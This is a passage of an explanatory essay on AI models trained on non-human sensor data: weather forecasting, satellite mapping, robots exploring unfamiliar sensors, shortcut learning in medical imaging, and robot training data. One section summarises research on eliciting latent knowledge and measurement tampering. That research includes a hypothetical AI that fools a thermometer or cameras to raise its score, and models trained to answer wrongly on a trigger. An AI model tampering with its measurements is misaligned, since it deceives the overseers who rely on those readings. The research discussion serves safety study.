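Conventional weather forecasts start with an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid. A physics program produces it by combining new observations with the program's previous forecast. A reanalysis applies the same method to past decades. Most AI weather models have trained on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), so they inherit its errors. According to Boucher and colleagues, the process behind ERA5 uses less than 5 percent of the available observations. They also cite George Craig's estimates that better forecasting models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and that better starting conditions could extend them by four or five.

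*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, a system that forecasts from observations without a conventional analysis of the atmosphere's current state. Instead, an encoder estimates that state, a processor steps it forward a day at a time, and a decoder produces local forecasts. The inputs include infrared and microwave readings from satellites and reports from weather stations, ships and balloons, and amount to about 8 percent of the observations available to conventional systems. On data from 2018, Aardvark matched or beat the main US global model at most lead times, except on one measure of mid-altitude pressure patterns. For most variables, it approached the accuracy of ECMWF's model, which was stronger than the US model.

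Allen and colleagues tested which instruments mattered by removing groups of observations and retraining the encoder each time. Without satellite data, its estimates became much worse for every variable. The most valuable satellite instruments were sounders in low orbit, which measure infrared and microwave radiation to estimate temperature and humidity at different heights. Ground and balloon readings mattered most for conditions near the surface.

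Aardvark still depended on the physics program for training. Many instruments have records too short to train a large model, so Allen and colleagues trained Aardvark first on ERA5 and then refined it on observations. They also scored the global forecasts against ERA5, which probably favoured a model trained to reproduce it.

GraphDOP uses no reanalysis. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (*AI-DOP*, 2026) found that GraphDOP's forecasts of air temperature near the ground in June 2022 started with an error of 1.8 degrees Celsius, compared with 2.4 for ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution. GraphDOP remained more accurate for about four days on temperature and for all ten days of the forecast on surface wind. Higher in the atmosphere outside the tropics, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better. GraphDOP's errors were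 larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

These scores compare both models with the kind of instrument readings that GraphDOP was trained to predict. The physics-based model forecasts averages over grid squares, and weather services normally adjust those averages before issuing a local forecast. Some of GraphDOP's advantage at the surface may therefore come from learning that adjustment.

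GraphDOP also learned relationships between instruments' readings that nobody had programmed into it. It can forecast high-altitude winds in areas with no direct wind observations, presumably by inferring them from other readings. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Learning from Nature* that it forms a single internal description of the atmosphere for all its instruments. For example, the same cloud appears in its predictions of infrared readings, visible light and the cloud cover that ground stations report. Forecasters already knew about clouds, but GraphDOP learned from observations alone how they affect each instrument's readings.

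The most accurate results come from combining raw observations with an analysis. WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally, receives the latest analysis and hourly satellite images in 11 visible and infrared channels. The images are at least five hours newer than the analysis. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, found that updating the model's forecasts every hour instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time for rain. The model also trains on readings from weather stations. At stations absent from its training data, its short-range temperature forecasts had up to 30 percent less error than its predecessor's and up to 40 percent less than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

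But stations are scarce in some regions, and the model at first made large errors in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues corrected this by adding 2,000 artificial station readings per hour taken from the analysis, so the physics program still supplied information where there were too few instruments.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) tested the effect of the training targets alone in a smaller experiment. It trained one forecasting model on a standard US analysis and an otherwise identical one on an analysis produced by a neural network. Over the next 18 hours, the model trained on the neural network's analysis had markedly smaller errors for wind and humidity near the ground, about the same errors for dew point, and slightly larger errors for temperature.

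### Combining radar, lasers and gravity

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind model of the same name that makes maps from several kinds of satellite data. Its training data contain more than 3 billion observations covering about 1.1 percent of the Earth's land. Besides visible and infrared images, they include radar, which works through cloud, and laser measurements of vegetation height. They also include data from GRACE, a pair of satellites that detect small changes in gravity as water accumulates underground or drains away.

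The model summarises each 10-metre square of land over a chosen period, such as a year, in a 64-byte embedding. During training, a decoder uses this embedding, along with the time and details such as the viewing angle, to reproduce what each instrument measured. Because the decoder receives those details separately, the embedding can mainly describe the land itself. The model also aligns its embeddings with Wikipedia articles about particular places and with records of where species live. The prediction task encourages the model to keep information that the text omits.

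Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops and detecting changes in land use. For each task they fitted a simple classifier or regression to at most a few hundred labelled examples per category. On average, AlphaEarth's errors were about 24 percent smaller than those of the best alternative for each task. This advantage shrank to about 10 percent with ten examples per category and about 4 percent with one, so the embeddings did not remove the need for labels.

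One task was to estimate evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, which images do not show directly. AlphaEarth explained 58 percent of the variation, and no alternative explained more than 20 percent. The reference values came from combining existing scientific models, so the test shows that AlphaEarth can reproduce an established estimate, but not that it found something unknown.

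Brown and colleagues also tested whether adding more modalities helps. They began with optical images, then added radar, laser, environmental and human-annotated data in turn. Performance was best with all of them, but the later additions helped less, and on some tasks the gains levelled off after the laser or environmental data. The order was fixed, so a late group may have contributed little because earlier ones already carried the same information. In the terms of the previous section, I(W;S|R) is small when R already includes a good substitute for S.

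AlphaEarth is general only in that one set of embeddings serves many kinds of map. Its results do not show that radar data would help a language model with anything besides geography. The closest evidence on broader models comes from experiments by Tong and colleagues, in which ordinary images and video left text prediction almost unchanged. A new modality may well have a similar effect, helping a lot with questions that depend on it and little with others. For example, training a chatbot on radio echoes might help it answer questions about who is in the next room but not questions about law.

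### Why new modalities are hard to add

Photographs are unusually easy to use for training because people take them for their own reasons and anyone can label them years later. In *Where Will All The Data Come From?*, Todd Murphey, a roboticist at Northwestern University, points out that data from sensors unlike human senses lacks both advantages. Someone usually has to pay for it, and the labels have to be recorded at the time of collection. If nobody noted where a person was standing when RF-Pose's radio took a reading, it is almost impossible to work out their position from the heatmap afterwards.

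Paired data are scarce for the same reason. RF-Pose's 50 hours of radio and video is about as much footage as YouTube users upload in six seconds. The two recordings also have to be closely synchronised. In RF-Pose they were out of sync by 7 milliseconds on average, long enough for a hand moving at 5 metres per second to travel 3.5 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues think such mismatches reduced the system's precision.

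New types of sensor data also lack a common format. Most cameras record red, green and blue to match human color vision, so a model trained on pictures from one camera can usually interpret pictures from another. Radio sensors have no such common reference. RF-Pose's heatmaps depend on the layout of its antennas and the frequencies it sweeps, and a different radio would produce different patterns from the same person. AlphaEarth uses a separate encoder for each input source, so every new instrument requires additional work.

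Even a single instrument can change over time, and a model may mistake that drift for a change in the world. Satellites also age and fail, and their replacements often measure slightly different wavelengths. By April 2026, ECMWF was running a GraphDOP prototype daily and delivering forecasts 10 minutes after the last observations came in. Boucher and colleagues list the loss of an instrument, the addition of new satellites and the removal of faulty readings among the problems they still have to solve.

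Machine olfaction, the use of sensors to detect and identify smells, has all these problems. A typical electronic nose contains several materials whose electrical resistance changes when gas molecules reach them. Humidity, temperature and age also change the resistance, and two devices of the same design can give different readings for the same cup of coffee. There is no large public archive of smells comparable to the pictures on the web. People can label smells as "fruity" or "burnt", but these labels describe only what a human nose detects. For an odourless gas such as carbon monoxide, the label has to come from another instrument or from someone who knows what is in the container.

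### Learning about a sensor by moving it

A robot could gather its own data when no dataset exists. In *Mechanical intelligence for learning embodied sensor-object relationships*, Prabhakar and Murphey (2022) developed a method for a robot to learn to predict an unfamiliar sensor's readings, choosing its movements to improve those predictions. They tested it in simulation with an electric sense like that of certain South American fish, which find prey in dark water by detecting distortions in an electric field. The simulated sensor returned 441 voltages, which changed noticeably only when the sensor was close to an object.

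The robot's model compresses a reading into two numbers and uses them to predict the reading at any other position. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A natural strategy would be to go wherever the uncertainty is greatest, but the robot may then keep returning to one place. Prabhakar and Murphey instead make the movement ergodic, which means that the time spent in each region matches the region's share of the total uncertainty:

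fraction of time in region A ≈ ∫_A φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the uncertainty at position x, scaled so that it adds up to 1 over the whole space. If 60 percent of the uncertainty is near an object, the robot spends about 60 percent of its time there and uses the rest to check elsewhere. As the model improves, φ changes and so does the path.

With the electric sense, the robot came to spend most of its time close to the object, although it had no information about where the object was or how the sensor worked. Prabhakar and Murphey then tested the same method with a simulated camera and a rubber duck on a table. This time the robot kept further away, at distances where the duck appeared towards the edge of the picture, although nobody had told it that a camera works at a distance and an electric sense does not. In both cases, the model trained on the robot's data reproduced the sensor's readings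 better than a model trained at random positions, even though the random sampling could jump anywhere without travelling. In another simulation with several objects, a robot that always sought the most information fixed on one of them, while the ergodic robot examined each.

Prabhakar and Murphey assumed that the robot already knew how its own movements worked, and for the electric sense they started the model with one reading from near the object. The model learned to predict readings, which is different from identifying the object. A model could predict the duck's appearance from every angle without connecting it to the word "duck" or to anything else it had learned, unless someone supplied a label or aligned the readings with another modality.

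The simulations also left out the drift and faults of real sensors. In Northwestern Engineering's *Answering How to Collect Data for Machine Learning*, Murphey said his group was already experimenting further and working with companies to run the method on physical hardware. He expects robots to eventually collect data for machine learning in general, as well as for their own use. He also warns that such systems need safety limits. Data are especially scarce on rare events such as car crashes or falls in a powered exoskeleton, and a machine designed to seek out events it cannot yet predict might cause such an accident.

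## How can people check what a model has learned from signals they cannot perceive?

A model trained on radio echoes or gravity readings may make correct predictions that no person could make from the same data. It may have found a real property of the world, or it may be relying on an artefact, a pattern that comes from the instrument or from how people gathered the data. Correct predictions alone don't show which. Medical imaging has good examples of both, because models have predicted traits that specialists can't see in the images, and researchers can check those predictions against patients' records.

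### Traits that doctors could not see

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The photographs came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The researchers tested the network on photographs of 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

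For yes-or-no traits, the table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. For the other traits, the table gives the model's average error, compared with the error from predicting the average value for everyone.

| Trait | Test patients | Model | Comparison |
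|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | both collections | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker (AUC) | UK Biobank | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (error in years) | UK Biobank | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Age (error in years) | EyePACS | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Systolic blood pressure (error in mmHg) | UK Biobank | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| Body mass index (error) | UK Biobank | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The result for sex was the most surprising. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from retinal fundus photographs better than chance.

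The network also used the photographs to predict heart attacks and similar events over the next five years, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. But the patient's age alone gave 0.66, so a network could score nearly as well by estimating age from the retina, without detecting anything about the heart. The estimate is also uncertain because only 150 such events occurred among the test patients.

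Five years later, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists had generally thought almost impossible. The chest X-rays came from about 244,000 patients in three hospital collections. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays of various body parts, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), chest X-ray models trained on one collection and tested on another still had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients.

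Gichoya and colleagues looked for the cue that let models predict race from X-rays, but did not find it. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, where bone appears, left the models' AUC at about 0.95. Models could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. Some could still predict it from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

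### A model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how an artefact can produce an impressive score. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

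The combined score was higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. About 91.5 percent of all X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9 percent of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and labelled every Mount Sinai picture as pneumonia would have an AUC equal to the average of these two shares:

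(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test patients. They also trained a network to identify which hospital a picture came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of pictures from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The network could identify the hospital without it, since most regions of the picture were enough on their own. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network used subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images.

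To test whether the pneumonia model used these marks, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
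| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model scored better on data from the hospitals it was trained on but tended to do worse on data from Indiana. This is strong evidence because Zech and colleagues varied the hospitals' disease rates themselves while keeping the overall rate constant.

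In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same problem in their COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

### Other hospitals and other instruments

Testing on sites and devices absent from the training data would have exposed the pneumonia model's flaw immediately. Such testing is less good at catching artefacts that many hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung would do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

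Something similar may explain part of the race result, which had passed this test. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the technical settings for taking and processing X-rays influence the predictions. Adjusting for differences in these settings also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that the patient's position relative to the machine is a major contributor, and that a model can identify race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey.

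Gichoya and colleagues found that models trained on images from a single machine could still predict race, so differences between machines can't be the whole explanation. But staff can position patients differently on the same machine. *RadDiff* (2026), which used software to describe how sets of X-rays differ, concludes that non-biological factors account for most of the ability to predict race. Its method can't support so strong a conclusion, because the model may not use the differences that the software describes.

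A worse result at a new site is also ambiguous. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that in one study of retinal photographs, accuracy at predicting sex fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent on outside data. The model may have relied partly on an artefact, or the new patients and cameras may have differed from the old ones. Small test sets add to the doubt. The Indiana collection, for example, contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

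Another check is to look for the same trait with an instrument that works on different physical principles. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to measure the retina's layers in depth. The same ophthalmology review describes a study in which models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from OCT volumes. A quirk in the colours of the photographs can't explain the OCT result. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that models could identify race from brain MRI scans in three datasets. MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves, so those models can't have relied on X-ray exposure.

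However, every instrument has its own artefacts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner among the known false cues. Two instruments can also share an error if the same clinic chose the patients or wrote the labels. If a second instrument finds nothing, it may just be unable to detect the property, as an ordinary camera is unable to detect a heartbeat under a thick coat.

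### Changing the suspected cue

Changing one factor and checking whether the model's output changes gives more direct evidence. Someone in the next room can raise an arm to test whether RF-Pose's skeleton does the same. Doctors can't change a patient's age, but they can photograph the same eye with two cameras on the same day. If the predicted age changes, the model is responding to the camera. To test predictions of blood pressure, they could photograph the eye before and after treatment, but a drug might alter the eye's blood vessels directly, and the prediction would then change because of the drug's effect on the eye rather than the change in blood pressure.

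Researchers can also alter images to see what affects a model's output. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to reproduce medical images without changing how a classifier labeled them. They then changed one visual feature at a time and kept the features that most affected the classifier's output. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examined the altered images and proposed explanations.

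Some features were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart, but others were artefacts. A classifier trained to detect low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye responded to eye makeup, and one trained to detect abnormal chest X-rays responded to underexposure. The method also found previously unknown differences between male and female retinas that seemed physiologically plausible. Lang and colleagues present these as hypotheses, because changing a picture shows what the classifier responds to but not why that feature accompanies the trait. The method can also miss any cue the generator has not learned to draw.

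Finding information inside a model is weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing the input and measuring the effect. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease from X-rays, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal numbers. The classifier's AUC was 0.623 on data from another hospital. Cropping the X-rays to the area around the lungs reduced this to 0.593 and barely changed diagnosis, at 0.738 instead of 0.742. But they also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information on race in disease models as in a network trained on everyday photographs. Some of the race information in a disease model may therefore play no part in its diagnoses.

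### Finding a physical explanation

People don't have to trust a model if they can identify the cue it uses and measure that cue themselves. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that predicts the sex of young adults from measurable features of the retina, with an AUC of 0.78. In women, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) was more oval on average, the retina reflected more green and blue light, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision.

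The formula scores well below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported, although the two studies tested different people. The rest of the signal remains unexplained. The 2026 paper *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

People may also accept an explanation because it sounds right. Poplin and colleagues mapped the image regions that mattered for each prediction and showed the maps to ophthalmologists, who did not know which trait each map was for. The maps for blood pressure highlighted blood vessels, which is reassuring. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, not the ones that produced the best results. Such a map also shows only which parts of an image the network used, so it would highlight the same place whether the network relied on a vessel's width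 or the camera's focus.

### When the sensor itself is wrong

All these checks depend on a reading that people can trust, such as the age in a patient's record. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describes a hypothetical case where people have no such reading. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras.

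Suppose an AI system runs a cold store and its score depends on a thermometer. It could keep the reading at 4 degrees by cooling the store, or by putting an ice pack on the thermometer while the milk turns sour. To predict the reading after each action, its model may have to represent where the ice pack is and what it does. The model would then contain information that the thermometer is wrong, while the people in charge see only 4 degrees. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report such latent knowledge, which affects its predictions but does not appear in its output.

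A model rewarded for correctly answering questions that people can check could learn to report the temperature of the milk, or to report what a person would conclude from the thermometer. Both give the same answers as long as the thermometer works, so this training can't ensure that the model learns to report the actual temperature. More sensors would help, but a capable system might be able to make those give false readings too.

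One approach is to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially when they used numbers from the middle layers. Another version of the paper adds that the probes worked on harder problems than those used to train them.

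That is encouraging, because people could train a probe on cases they can verify and then apply it to cases they cannot. But Mallen and colleagues planted the errors and knew the right answers. An AI system that had learned to mislead a sensor might represent the truth in a way a simple probe would miss.

Measurement tampering means making readings look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) treats detecting it as an open problem. The paper calls for more realistic tests, better techniques, and experiments that train a system to act and that measure more directly whether detection succeeds. It argues that much of this work was already possible with the AI systems of 2023.

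## How much robot data exists, who gathers it, and what does it leave out?

Robotics has no existing archive like the hundreds of thousands of X-rays and eye photographs that clinics took to treat patients and researchers later used to train models. Training a policy by imitation requires recordings that pair what a robot sensed with what it did next, and few people made any until robot developers began to pay for them.

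Developers get their data in five main ways, which differ mostly in how closely the recording matches the robot and how much human time each one takes.

| Source | What it records | Who does the work | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images, joint positions and commands of a real robot | A person steering the robot | A robot and an operator for every hour | Usually touch, and anything the operator sees but the robot's cameras miss |
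| Handheld grippers | Video and the gripper's movements | A person doing the task with the gripper | Devices and paid time, but no robot | The arm and joints of the robot that will later do the task |
| Egocentric video | Video, sometimes with hand tracking | A person wearing a camera | Cameras and paid time | Forces and exact finger positions |
| Simulation | Every quantity the program computes | A computer, after people have built the scenes | Programming and computing | Physics that the program omits or gets wrong |
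| Deployed robots | Sensor readings and commands during paid work | The robot, with some human assistance | A robot good enough to sell | Variety, since most such robots repeat one task |

Teleoperation gives the closest match between the data and the robot. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that, for each moment in a recording, the model receives the camera images and the robot's state and learns to predict the operator's next action, such as a set of joint angles. A large advantage is that the recording contains only movements this robot can make. But Potter believes only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful.

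*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by a team at the Chinese data supplier Maniformer, describes how demanding it is to collect robot data. Six operators took five to seven weeks to raise their output from 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. Operators felt discomfort after about an hour with a screen, but after only 19 minutes with a virtual reality headset. Adding a fifth of a second of delay to a simulated robot doubled the average time operators took to reach a two-centimetre target, from 13 to 26 seconds. The data also includes the operators' pauses and corrections, and policies trained on recordings with unnecessary detours reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance.

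People can do the task themselves with a handheld gripper. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* reports that Generalist AI, a robotics startup, sent thousands of grippers to people around the world, who wear them like gloves while tying zip ties or opening bags of chips.

Egocentric video needs even less equipment. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free. Its cleaners wore caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robot developers. A program then has to work out from a flat picture exactly where each finger was, which is difficult.

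Deployed robots produce data as a by-product. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, points out in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data. Much of it would be repetitive, since a welding robot makes the same movements all day. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does save the data from its machines, which sort parcels of many shapes. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in.

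### Open datasets and company claims

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released ABC-130K, which it describes as the largest open teleoperation dataset to date. The dataset's 134,806 recordings cover 195 tasks and average about 95 seconds each. Allshire and colleagues did much of their development on an internal collection of 7,000 hours, twice what they released. Pooling open datasets does not raise the total much. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 datasets from 17 types of robot and had 5,166 hours after cleaning.

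Companies claim far more, and outsiders can't check their figures. Davison reports in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the data company Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours in one year. Davison mostly describes the collection as a mix of human teleoperators and robots that gather data on their own. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours, growing by over 10,000 a week. The company's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports over half a million. Five months at 10,000 hours a week would add about 220,000 hours, so the two announcements are at least consistent.

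The largest claims come from China. *机器人低质数据泛滥* ("A flood of low-quality robot data") (Peng, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, quotes Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, as saying that companies began to use about 200,000 hours of data from handheld grippers in late 2025, and that many now claim a million hours. Some customers want ten million hours.

| Collection | Main source | Size in hours | Status |
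|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots at 21 institutions | about 2,000 | Open |
| AgiBot World | Two-armed robots | about 3,000 | Open |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperation | 3,553 | Open |
| Scale AI | Teleoperation and autonomous collection | over 100,000 | Company claim |
| Ambi Robotics | Deployed sorting machines | about 190,000 | Company claim |
| Maniformer | Teleoperation | 207,030 | Company claim |
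| Generalist AI | Devices worn by people | over 500,000 | Company claim |
| Several Chinese companies | Grippers and egocentric video | about 1 million each | Company claims |

An hour of data contains different information in each row. Teleoperation data includes the commands that moved a particular robot, while egocentric video includes none. Recordings also vary in length. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports over a million recordings in AgiBot World, more than seven times as many as in ABC-130K, although the total hours are similar.

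Much of the data may also be useless to its buyer. When Peng asked about a rumour that one company had bought a million hours and could use only 10 to 20 percent, Yao said it was true. He blames suppliers for filming whatever is convenient before asking customers what they need, creating a glut of single-camera videos of bare hands folding clothes. Some suppliers sell the same recordings repeatedly at falling prices. Yao's company also sells data, so he has a reason to criticise competitors, but Generalist AI also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

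In most of these collections, a person performs the task. The data therefore mainly ease the recording limit, by capturing everyday hand movements that would otherwise go unrecorded. They do little about the reach limit, since a person has to be there, or the sense limit, since most of the sensors are ordinary cameras. Ambi's machines are a partial exception. They have sorted over 100 million packages and need help only a few times an hour, so probably nobody watched them sort most of those packages.

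### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data and took nearly a year to collect. He concludes that at this rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's.

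The size of the gap is about right. The largest known text datasets in 2024 had up to 15 trillion tokens, and a typical adult reads about 250 words per minute:

15 × 10¹² tokens × 0.8 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 91,000 years.

This assumes a person reads 24 hours a day. LeCun's figure of 170,000 years was for a smaller dataset, but he assumed eight hours of reading a day.

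The waiting time is much less certain, because it assumes that collection stays at one year of data per calendar year. Generalist AI says it already collects 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of data per calendar year. The full 100,000 years of data is about 880 million hours, which would take roughly 1,700 years to collect at that rate, or about 11 years if the rate doubled annually.

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg also points out that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. But many people can work at once, and if each recorded for 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 people could produce the whole amount in one year. With only 10 to 20 percent of the data usable, it would take five to ten times as many people. That would be extremely expensive, but the obstacle is money and labour rather than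 time.

Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing text with video. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 30 tokens per second, a million hours of video from one camera contain about 108 billion tokens. Measured in tokens, 15 trillion tokens of text is about 140 times as much data as the video; measured in hours, it is about 880 times as much. Neither ratio measures how much data a robot needs. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because physical tasks are more complex. But many robot policies start from a model already trained on other data. For example, one of the two models that Allshire and colleagues trained builds on Gemma 3, which was already trained on text and images.

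Generalist AI rejects the idea of a gap altogether, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its evidence is that a model's error at predicting the next action falls steadily as the pretraining data grow, following

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where L is the error, D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each group of tasks. With α = 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7 percent. This formula supports the case for collecting more, but it sits awkwardly with the heading. If the error still falls with every doubling, lack of data is still limiting the model.

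Goldberg proposes selling robots that do one job well and collect data as they work. His company, Ambi, gathered 22 years of data in four years this way, at about seven seconds per package. Waymo's robot taxis also collect data as they drive. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, and argues that conventional engineering, such as programmed motion planning, can make the robots reliable enough to start it. Ambi's success gives him a stake in this view. The method also starts with narrow data, so a robot learns little about washing a pan from handling a million parcels.

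Another possible source is the video already on the internet. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which must be far too low, since users upload 500 hours per minute, or about 30,000 years of video annually. His main objection to this source is that researchers can track hands in a video only approximately. He does not expect them to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future.

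### What a simulator can add

A simulated robot can practise without an operator and much faster than a physical robot. According to Understanding AI, the humanoid robot company Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times, with a program scoring each attempt. The resulting policy worked on the physical robot. Skild, which develops foundation models for robots, trained a policy on the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice. That policy could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

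Handling objects is harder to learn this way. A robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, and so never get a reward to learn from. Understanding AI describes an experiment from 2017 in which a simulated robot failed to learn hammering when it was scored only on success. With extra points for partial progress, it learned the task in 50 hours of training, but with an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

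Contact is also difficult to simulate accurately. Suppose that a robot lifts a glass by pressing on each side with force N. Friction can hold the glass only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface, m is the mass of the glass, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a glass of 0.3 kilograms and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it takes 7.4.

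If the simulator's makers forgot that water makes glass slippery, a simulated robot could lift wet glasses a billion times with 4 newtons of force and never drop one. In the terms used earlier, if R is the program and all the measurements behind it, and S is the simulated data, then I(W;S|R) is zero. Everything the simulator produces follows from R and random numbers, so running it for longer adds no information about real glasses.

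Simulation can still add skill, as self-play did for AlphaZero. Developers often vary friction at random from one simulated attempt to the next. A policy trained this way can learn to squeeze harder when an object starts to slide, although it doesn't learn how slippery any real glass is. The robot gets that information from its own sensors when it lifts the glass.

To test how far such variation can go, a research group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 environments. A policy trained on this data worked on a real robot for several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The group did not attempt cloth, liquids or tight fits, which it considers open challenges. Most experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less optimistic about simulation than the project's co-supervisor, Ranjay Krishna. Zhang Heng, founder of the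 simulation company Motphys, told Peng that real robots will supply a shrinking share of training data. But Peng also reports that Chinese simulators still make large errors when simulating poured water, towels and clothes.

### When the operator knows more than the robot

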